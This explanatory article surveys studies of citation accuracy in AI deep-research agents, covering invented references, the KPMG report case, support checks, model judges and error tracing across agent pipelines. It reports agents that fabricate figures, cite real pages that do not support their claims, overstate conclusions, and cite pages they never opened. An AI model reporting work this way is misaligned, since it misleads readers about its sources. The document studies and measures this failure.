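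Between 10 and 20 percent of the links stayed unknown. Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to open a sample of 600 unknown links from the models' earlier answers. About 32 percent showed the page, 57 percent showed a paywall or a block, and 11 percent were dead.

The tool helps only if the model uses its results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers were dead. A more capable model could also replace a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim, and urlhealth would not detect the mismatch.

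### References without links

Many reports cite journal articles and books by author, title and year, without a link. A reader can check such a reference by searching for the title in a catalogue such as Google Scholar or Crossref, comparing the cited authors with those in the record, and looking up the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles.

All the details in a reference need to match the same work. If the title and DOI match but one author is wrong, the source exists but the reference contains a mistake. If the DOI leads to a different article and no catalogue lists the title, the reference is probably invented. A working identifier doesn't prove that the cited source exists, because models sometimes attach real identifiers to invented titles. Rao and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. All five titles were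 invented, and their identifiers in PubMed, a medical database, belonged to unrelated papers.

Partly invented references are harder to spot. Fortune (2026) reported on faulty references in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Some references combined details from several real papers. Others were based on a real paper but expanded an author's initial into a guessed first name, added or dropped an author, or paraphrased the title.

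In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a checker for such references and a test to compare it with other checkers. Their program extracts the details of each reference and searches the web for matching records. If it finds no good match, it searches Google Scholar and publishers' pages. It accepts a reference only if the title, authors, venue, year and identifier are all consistent with a record, with some tolerance for name formats and for papers that first appeared as preprints. It classes any other reference as fake, including one that cites a real paper but names the wrong author.

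The table shows how five checkers did on references from real papers and on a second set in which Shi and colleagues created the fakes.

| Checker | Fake references caught, real papers (of 467) | Genuine references flagged, real papers (of 2,889) | Genuine references flagged, second set (of 3,586) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 (95.1%) | 149 (5.2%) | 136 (3.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75.2%) | 412 (14.3%) | 511 (14.2%) |
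| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (74.7%) | 756 (26.2%) | 3,364 (93.8%) |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 338 (72.4%) | 1,358 (47.0%) | 623 (17.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78.4%) | 1,379 (47.7%) | 0 (0%) |

CiteAudit did best in a test that its own developers designed and labelled. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent, but GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in one set and nearly half in the other. The researchers also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of the erratic results. A user who asks a chatbot whether a reference is real should check that it searched for the source.

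False alarms matter most when fake references are rare. If 20 of 1,000 references were fake, CiteAudit would catch 19 at the rates above and also flag about 50 genuine references, so only 27 percent of its warnings would be right. For GPTZero, the figure would be about 3 percent. A warning from either tool is a reason to look up the reference by hand.

Another way to filter references is to keep those that several models give. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers 69,557 references from ten models. Overall, 16.5 percent of the references were accurate, compared with 95.6 percent of those given by at least three models. This filter probably works best for famous papers, and it may discard a real but obscure source that only one model found.

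### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many invented references reach the scientific literature. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They avoided the false-alarm problem by estimating the total without deciding which individual references were invented.

The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues and matched 95.1 percent. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33 percent unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54 percent, and they searched for the rest in Google Scholar.

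Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and gaps in the catalogues. Zhao and colleagues used this earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later increase to language models. For example, if 1.0 percent of references had been unmatched in 2021 and 1.4 percent in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4 percent of the 2025 references were invented.

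By August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references was 0.39 percent on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, three websites where researchers post papers before or without peer review. It was 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. These rates correspond to about 12,700 invented references a month across the four collections. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trend to August continued to the end of the year.

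These rates are far below the 3 to 13 percent in the link audit, but the two studies measured different things. The papers include references that people chose without any AI, and the papers' authors had a chance to remove bad ones. The study also counts only references whose titles don't exist, so it would miss a real title listed with the wrong authors.

The rise was steepest from mid-2024, before Google launched the first deep-research product in December, so these products cannot have started it. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). This is consistent with language models being the cause, but it does not show which tools the authors used.

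Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Journals caught few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3 percent of those references remained in the published versions.

Invented references can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented title that authors copied from one another could pass. A safer check is to find the work itself, or a record from its publisher.

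### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, which described how companies and public bodies around the world were using AI. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong.

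GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines each of the report's 45 references. Five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 resembled real sources but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to match with confidence. One reference gave the title "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications" and the year 2019. The closest match was a press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", which did not mention AI.

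The KPMG references contained no web addresses, so a link audit could not have tested them. A strict title check would have rejected 40 of the 45, although most of those had a likely source. Readers need to know whether a reference is a garbled version of a real document or entirely invented, because they can check the claim only against a real document.

GPTZero sells the checking tool it used and acknowledges that the tool produces false alarms. In this case an in-house expert also reviewed the references, and the company published its reasons for each verdict. The four organisations' complaints are separate evidence that the report contained false claims, but they do not explain how the references came to be wrong.

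Nobody has shown that KPMG used a deep-research agent. GPTZero suspects "an LLM research tool" because a person would be unlikely to paraphrase titles as consistently as the reference list did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed, so the case can't be counted as a failure of any particular agent.

GPTZero also found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the KPMG report in their answers. While the report was online, a correct link to it would have passed any check that the source existed.

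## Checking that the sources say what the report says

A working link shows only that a page exists. In the speed-limit example, a report might state that 30 km/h limits cut road injuries by 10 percent across Europe and link to the university evaluation. The link works and the 10 percent figure is in the evaluation, but the evaluation covers only one city. This is misattribution, which means citing a real source for something it does not say. To catch it, a person or a model has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

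*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do. For example, an evaluation of a speed limit in one city can fully support a claim about that city but be weak evidence for setting a national limit. Audits of deep-research agents rarely check the third. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source, and the source's reliability.

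### The procedure

Whether a person or a model does the work, a support check has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims, leaving out introductions and other text with nothing to check.
2. Pair each claim with the links attached to it.
3. Open each source and find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Mark whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it.

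Each step involves a choice that can change the result. For example, a report might say "Injuries fell by 10 percent after the new limit, and residents reported less noise," when the evaluation supports the injury figure but contains nothing about noise. A checker who splits the sentence finds one supported claim and one unsupported claim, while a checker who keeps it whole has to call it partly supported or fail it.

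When a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, it is also unclear which sentences the link covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies the link to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to the nearest sentence that makes a claim. If the source supports just the last sentence, the link passes one check out of three under the first rule. Under the second, it passes its only check, and the other two sentences count as uncited.

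How a study counts partial support can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart health and diabetes. The models had to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation, and a model judge decided whether the quotations supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims. Its quotations supported at least part of the claim in 97.7 percent of cases, but the whole claim in only 37.1 percent. GPT-5.4 fully supported 75.6 percent of its claims.

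The researchers then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, and Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 percent. Many of its claims had failed because its quotations left out part of the supporting text, and a checker who read the whole section would have passed them.

Checking every citation in a long report takes a long time, so a reader may prefer to check a random sample. If ten randomly chosen citations all hold up, up to 26 percent of the report's citations could still be bad at the 95 percent confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If thirty hold up, that limit falls to about 10 percent.

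### Citation accuracy and thoroughness

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, record the results of a support check in two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation table marks which sources each statement cites. The support table marks which sources actually support it, whether or not the statement cites them. Their illustrative answer has seven statements and five sources:

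| Statement | Sources it cites | Cited sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | None |
| 7 | None | None |

Four of the seven citations in the answer point to a source that supports the statement, so the answer's citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57 percent.

The support table has ten marks, because some sources support statements that do not cite them. Source 4, for example, supports statement 1. Citation thoroughness is the share of these ten supporting pairs that the answer cites, which is 4/10, or 40 percent. In symbols, let *C*ᵢⱼ be 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and let *S*ᵢⱼ be 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Both are otherwise 0. Then:

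- citation accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ
- citation thoroughness = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *S*ᵢⱼ

An agent can raise either measure while lowering the other. If it cited all five sources after each of the seven statements, its thoroughness would be 100 percent, but only 10 of its 35 citations would be accurate. If it gave a single correct citation, its accuracy would be 100 percent and its thoroughness 10 percent.

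DeepTRACE also reports the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. In the example, one of the seven statements is filler, and only statement 3 of the remaining six lacks support from every listed source, so the unsupported share is 1/6. Statement 6 is not counted as unsupported because another listed source supports it, although its own citation is wrong.

Citation recall, a stricter measure, is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by the sources they cite. If the filler is statement 7, which has no citation, recall in the example is 4/6. A reader who followed the links would find support for two-thirds of the relevant statements, even though the source list as a whole supports five-sixths.

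### DeepTRACE's results from August 2025

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems through their ordinary web pages and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of contentious issues. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. A model judge, GPT-5 by default, split the answers into statements and compared them with the text of the sources. The researchers excluded sources that would not load, about 15 percent of the total.

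| System | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) | One-sided answers to debate questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 54.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 69.7 |
| You.com deep research | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 94.8 |
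| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 63.1 |

*DeepTRACE* gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 percent in the table and 40.3 percent in the text. The figure is labeled "borderline" (50 to 90 percent) in the table and "problematic" (below 50 percent) in the text. Each label matches its figure, so the labels don't help identify the misprint.

Other figures are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or roughly six citations per answer. At 58 percent accuracy, three or four of those citations correctly supported the statements they were attached to. But DeepTRACE classed only 22.5 percent of Perplexity's statements as relevant, and 97.5 percent of those as unsupported, which leaves an average of about 0.2 relevant, supported statements per answer. The figures can agree only if nearly all of the correct citations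 were attached to irrelevant statements.

The best result, 12.5 percent unsupported statements for GPT-5 deep research, is doubtful too. That figure and the system's 87.5 percent relevant statements add up to exactly 100. The two measures also add up to 100 for GPT-5 with web search and for a second You.com agent. They have different denominators, so they shouldn't be expected to add up to 100, and a mistake in calculating or copying them seems likely. GPT-5 deep research also had the highest citation accuracy, so it may well have been the best of these systems, but the range from 12.5 to 97.5 percent unsupported statements is weak evidence of how far apart they were.

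DeepTRACE calls an answer one-sided unless it includes statements both for and against the position in the question. In its tests, GPT-5 deep research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not. The debate questions are leading, and a user who asks for reasons for a ban may want only those. The result still shows a limit of citation checks, because every claim in a one-sided answer can have a source that supports it without the reader learning that good evidence exists on the other side.

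### The PwC audit of 14 models

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC published a larger comparison of models in May 2026. They gave each model the same kind of search agent and had it write cited reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program extracted the links and the sentences that cited them, then tested whether each link worked. A model judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

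| Model | Working links (%) | Relevant pages (%) | Supported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
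| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

More than 94 percent of the links from each of the 11 frontier models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. The other three models, which have open weights, each produced a cited report for at most 40 percent of the questions, and their support rates ranged from 24 to 51 percent.

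The links in these reports nearly always lead to live pages about the right subject, so a reader who only skims a page can easily miss that it doesn't support the claim.

Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below Opus 4.5, but this comparison may rest on fewer than the 130 questions that Onweller and colleagues describe. They report the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report, and two of those shares, 96.7 and 83.3 percent, are impossible with 130 questions. All the reported shares are possible with 30 questions (96.7 percent is 29/30 and 83.3 percent is 25/30).

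### Support at different search depths

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported claims (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, supported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The share of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent at every depth, while support fell by 61.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 points for Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues describe the average fall as about 42 percent, but it is 42 percentage points. Relative to its starting level, support fell by 79 percent for GPT-5.4 and 28 percent for Opus 4.6.

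The paper gives no error ranges for these figures and no number of citations at each depth. The percentages are consistent with quite small samples: GPT-5.4's 78.6 percent with two tool calls could be 11 citations out of 14, which would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Even with samples that small, chance could hardly explain a fall of 62 points, but Opus 4.6's fall of 22 points would be less certain.

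Support, as Onweller and colleagues measured it, almost certainly fell with depth. The order of the scores is better evidence of this than any single score. In both columns, support falls at every step except one, where two neighbouring scores are slightly out of order. If depth made no difference, seven scores would be at least this close to perfect order about once in 720 tries (7 of 5,040 possible orders).

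But their method may have exaggerated the fall. For the relevance check, they cut each source to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, which is usually enough to show a page's topic but not to include a figure on page 12 of a PDF. The paper mentions this cut only for relevance, but if the support check used it too, the judge would have marked many accurate citations as unsupported, and the results would show the same mixture of high relevance and low support.

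The rule that applies a link to earlier sentences could have a similar effect. An agent that puts one link at the end of a long paragraph would fail several checks if the link was meant only for the last sentence. The judge also scored uncertain cases as zero, so they count toward the unsupported share.

These rules would lower the scores at every depth. They would make scores decline with depth only if their effect grew as the agent searched more, perhaps because deeper searches led to longer documents or to longer paragraphs with a single link. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by having people read the full sources at each depth. GPT-5.4's 62-point fall may therefore reflect a change in how it placed its links as well as in how accurately it used its sources.

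### How more searching can weaken citations

OpenRouter's tests with different search budgets showed that more searching greatly improves BrowseComp scores. This is consistent with the PwC result, because agents use the extra pages differently for a short answer than for a long report.

On BrowseComp, the agent needs only one name, such as a novelist's, and nobody checks which page it cites. Useless pages do no harm as long as another page contains the clue that identifies the novelist. In a report, the agent has to keep every figure attached to the page it came from. It is unlikely to confuse two pages, but if it has 80 pages open on speed limits, many of them will contain a percentage fall in injuries, and it can easily attach one city's figure to another city's study. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the larger volume of material dilutes the model's attention, although their experiment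 did not test the cause.

Longer searches also change what the agent writes. Suppose it writes 10 claims after two tool calls, 8 of them supported, and 60 claims after 150 calls, 35 of them supported. Citation accuracy falls from 80 to 58 percent, but the report has 27 more supported claims and 23 more unsupported ones. The early claims may also be the easiest, such as the date a city adopted the limit, while later ones compare studies and need more careful wording.

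An agent can search many times without reading much. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs of two models that each wrote 65 reports using web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna relied almost entirely on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. When an agent works this way, more searches give it more snippets, but not the caveats further down the page.

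### How reliable the judges are

Nearly all of these results depend on a model judge, and a judge that rejects good citations makes an agent look worse than it is. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people repeat 100 of the judge's support checks and found a correlation of 0.62 between the judge's labels and the human ones. If half of the statements had support and the judge erred equally in both directions, that correlation would mean the judge and the humans disagreed on about 19 checks in 100. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

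The PwC team tested judges more thoroughly in a follow-up, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a report on 25 subjects and deliberately introduced errors into about 60 percent of its claims. One false claim was that the Taylor series is a finite sum, when the cited textbook describes it as infinite. Six models labelled each of the 624 claim-citation pairs, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. The team then compared eight judges' verdicts with these labels.

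The judges rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the most obvious ones. They did worse on good citations, wrongly rejecting between 18 and 47 percent of them. Price made little difference, and no judge was clearly better than the rest at assessing factual support.

Readers can use these error rates to correct a published score. Let *s* be the true share of claims that are supported by their citations, *b* the share of supported claims that the judge rejects, and *a* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The published score is then *m* = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*, so the true share is *s* = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

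GPT-5.4-mini rejected the smallest share of good citations of any judge, 18 percent, and its other published scores imply that it accepted about 14 percent of bad ones. With these error rates, GPT-5 Mini's 39 percent in the PwC audit would correspond to a true share of good citations of about 37 percent. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 percent of good citations and accepted only about 2 percent of bad ones. With its error rates, the same 39 percent would correspond to a true share of about 72 percent.

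Claude Opus 4.5's support rate of 77 percent would become 93 percent if corrected with the lenient judge's error rates, and 147 percent with the strict judge's. A rate above 100 percent is impossible, so the PwC judge cannot have been that strict on ordinary reports. The correction is only an illustration, but it shows that a support rate means little without the judge's error rates.

The human-reviewed labels may be too strict. Leung and colleagues left about 40 percent of the claims unedited, yet only 18.4 percent of the pairs passed the support check, so more than half of the unedited claims apparently failed. Perhaps the original text had weak citations, or the reviewer too readily accepted the six models' verdicts when they all agreed. In the 115 cases where the models disagreed about support, no model matched the reviewer's final decision more than 67 percent of the time.

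### Audits with human checkers

People have checked far fewer citations than models have. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported an early test of news citations by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in total. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts that, when pasted into an ordinary Google search, returned the original article in the first three results.

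The tools often gave a wrong or speculative answer instead of declining, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools linked to copies of an article on other sites instead of the original. None of the eight tools was a deep-research agent, and all have since changed, so the test is mainly of historical interest. The tools also had to find the source of a given passage, which is the reverse of checking whether a cited source supports a claim.

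The best-known audit in medicine is SourceCheckup (2025), which used a model as the judge. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. This measure is much stricter than the share of claims that are supported, because one unsupported statement makes the whole response fail. If each statement independently had a 93 percent chance of being supported, a response with ten statements would pass only 48 percent of the time (0.93¹⁰).

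*Beyond fabrication* (2026) used human labels to classify unsupported numbers in scientific papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. Each number in these papers should match a value in the agent's files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, run, metric or statistic, and six did not appear in the files. After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, the share of real but misplaced values was 81 percent.

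Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the new method with the baseline's score. A checker who only searches the source for the number would miss such errors. In the speed-limit example, the evaluation might give both a raw fall of 25 percent and an adjusted fall of 10 percent. If a report called 25 percent the adjusted figure, the checker would find "25 percent" in the source but would have to read the passage carefully to notice the mistake. Web sources are messier than an agent's own files, so the 81 percent may not apply to deep-research reports.

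### Audits of models released since June 2026

The DeepTRACE and PwC audits cover models that their makers have since replaced. Studies from autumn 2026 test newer models, but none repeats the PwC measurements.

Singha Roy and colleagues looked for what they call smoothing, in which a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources justify. One report stated that a method for training a model across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data. The sources showed that the method reduces the problem, but performance still worsens as the differences grow. A simple support check might pass such a claim because the sources support part of it.

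Their program extracts a report's main conclusions and searches all the documents the report cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table gives the results on ResearcherBench, one of the four sets of research questions they used.

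| System | Conclusions checked | Score of 3 or more: materially overstated (%) | Score of 4 or more: severely overstated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 430 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 443 | 28.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 445 | 51.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 435 | 59.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93.4 | 35.3 |

Two people scored 73 of the conclusions for comparison. The judge gave exactly the same score as one of them 56 percent of the time, and the two people matched each other 58 percent of the time. But when the judge found a material overstatement, that person agreed only 62 percent of the time. If the same rate held for Gemini, about 58 percent of its conclusions would still count as materially overstated, plus any that the judge had missed. The judge was probably too strict again, but that would not easily explain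 such a wide gap between Gemini and the GPT-5.6 models.

Models' failure to open the pages they cite explains only part of the overstatement. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, including the caveats, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 23 percent for Luna and from 61 to 51 percent for Sonnet 5.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored the evidence in reports from nine current products on 40 tasks. ChatGPT's deep research (GPT-6) scored highest, with 86.1 out of 100. Claude's Research (Opus 5) scored 69.6, and Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) scored 46.1. The score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims, so it is not a percentage of supported claims. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, whose agent came second with 83.6.

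Evidence was also the dimension on which their judge agreed least with a human reviewer. The two made the same choice (one report, the other or a tie) for 47 of 80 pairs, or 58.75 percent, compared with 78.75 percent on reasoning. The reviewer worked from the reports, so the human choices may also reflect how well supported a report looked. This study and the smoothing study both took questions from DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, so they are not fully independent tests, but they used different methods and Gemini's agent did poorly in both. On DeepResearch Bench in 2025, however, 81.44 percent of its citations passed a simple support check. Perhaps its citations often support the individual facts but not the conclusions it draws from them.

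In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on the narrower task of finding out whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases, an answer described an earlier paper as answering the question completely or in all but one important respect. A separate check found that 34 of those descriptions were wrong because the earlier paper differed from the question in several important respects.

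GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, did the grading, and no person confirmed its verdicts. As a separate task, Zyskind had each model check how its own ordinary answers had described the cited papers, usually with the full text. The models largely agreed with the grader, and together they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions it had marked wrong.

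## Finding where errors enter a report, and reducing them

A failed citation check shows that a claim and its source don't match, but not why. Suppose a report says injuries fell 10 percent and cites a page that doesn't support this. The searcher may have dropped a condition when it summarised the page, the researcher may have merged two cities' results into one note, or the orchestrator may have attached the wrong link even though the notes were right. These faults lower the final score equally but need different repairs.

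### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues locate faults by comparing each agent's output only with the material that agent received. If a searcher invents a figure and the researcher copies it faithfully, the error counts against the searcher. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, looks for four types of error in this order and stops at the first one it finds:

- **Invention:** the agent's input does not fully support the sentence.
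- **Reliance on uncited input:** the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of notes that have no citation.
- **Missing citation:** notes with citations support the sentence, but the sentence itself has none.
- **Incomplete citation:** the sentence has a citation but omits a source it needs.

An invention in this sense can still be true. In one case, the orchestrator added details that were missing from its notes but appeared on the cited page, perhaps because the model had learned them in training.

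One AI-Q report stated that, according to a 2023 OECD survey, large public-pension investors hold about 6 to 7 percent of their assets in infrastructure, and public pension reserve funds about 9 percent. It linked to the OECD's report. The test of the orchestrator goes as follows:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the orchestrator's input that supports the sentence. It finds a researcher's note with both figures, so the orchestrator did not invent them.
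2. The judge sets aside any passages without a citation. The note cites the OECD report, so it stays, and it still supports the sentence.
3. The judge keeps only passages whose citations also appear in the report's sentence. Both cite the OECD report, so the orchestrator passes.

The judge then repeats the test on the researcher that wrote the note. The researcher's documents contain the figures, so it did not invent them either. But the note cites only the OECD report, and when the judge sets aside the other documents, the figures are no longer supported. The researcher therefore introduced the error by citing its sources incompletely. The orchestrator copied the claim and its link together, and could not have detected the problem from its input.

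Rewording can make an early error harder to spot. In another AI-Q run, a researcher agent invented commands for scheduling capacity on a Google cloud service and cited the real documentation, which does not contain them. The orchestrator reduced the invented procedure to a vague remark about scheduled limits and kept the link to the documentation.

### Results for three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit, the third-ranked system, uses the small open-weights model gpt-oss-20b in every role. They took 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. They also traced the faulty sentences in the final reports back to an agent, and the last column of the table shows the results.

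| System | Agent and task | Sample | Samples with an error (%) | Share of final-report errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets from one page | 189 | 3.8 | 0 |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summary of several pages | 192 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 200 | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 193 | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets from one page | 110 | 6.4 | 0 |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | 110 | 0.9 | 0 |
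| MS-Agent | Researcher | 170 | 46.6 | 0 |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 190 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 183 | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | 154 | 14.9 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 200 | 50.0 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 176 | 92.5 | 100 |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. Comparing the error rates of AI-Q's snippets (3.8 percent) and summaries (62.0 percent) exaggerates the effect, because snippets are copied from the page and checked only for whether the page as a whole supports them. MS-Agent's one-page summaries are a fairer comparison because a model writes them, and only 0.9 percent had an error. But MS-Agent and AI-Q use different models to write summaries, and Hirsch and colleagues did not test one model on both kinds, so part of the gap may come from the models.

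In AI-Q's reports, 200 errors were traced to the orchestrator and 35 to the researcher. About 31 percent of the final errors were invented claims, and the rest were citation faults. The researcher's small share is surprising because 70.8 percent of its sampled sentences had an error. Some of those errors never reach the report because the orchestrator doesn't use every note. Others are missed because the trace works backward from the final report and stops at the first faulty agent. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its link, only the orchestrator's error counts. The orchestrator's 84.7 percent share therefore includes sentences that were already wrong when it received them, and repairing the orchestrator alone would leave those claims unsupported.

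The other two systems failed differently. Nearly all the errors that began at MS-Agent's orchestrator were citation errors, some because it cited internal note numbers that mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95 percent of the errors were invented content, often a precise statistic cited to a real page that does not contain it. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was 7.1 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 58.7 percent for AI-Q. Its quality score on DeepResearch Bench was still competitive with MS-Agent's, so a buyer who looked only at that score would not have seen the problem.

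Hirsch and colleagues suggest that weaker models fabricate more. In AI-Q, fabrications accounted for 79 percent of the errors by the researcher, which runs on a small model, and 31 percent of those by the orchestrator, which runs on GPT-5.2. TrajectoryKit fits the pattern, but a proper test would swap the models and keep everything else the same.

To check the judge, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. The judge's label matched theirs exactly 76 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so a single verdict is weak evidence and the split between error types is approximate. The orchestrator's lead over the researcher in AI-Q is probably too large for mislabelling to explain.

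### Early errors in commercial agents

Tracing of this kind needs complete logs, which commercial products do not publish. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, 2026) reconstructed the steps of five commercial agents from what their web pages display, and also studied an open-source agent from Salesforce. They used 75 questions on which two other agents had made many errors, and 25 they had altered so that no correct answer existed. The error rates they found are therefore probably higher than in ordinary use.

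Between 10 and 15 percent of each agent's claims had no support in anything it had retrieved. Misattribution varied more, from 7.5 percent of claims for OpenAI's agent to 21.4 percent for Salesforce's. OpenAI's agent had the lowest rate of misattribution but the second-highest rate of unsupported claims (14.6 percent), a difference that a single error rate would have hidden.

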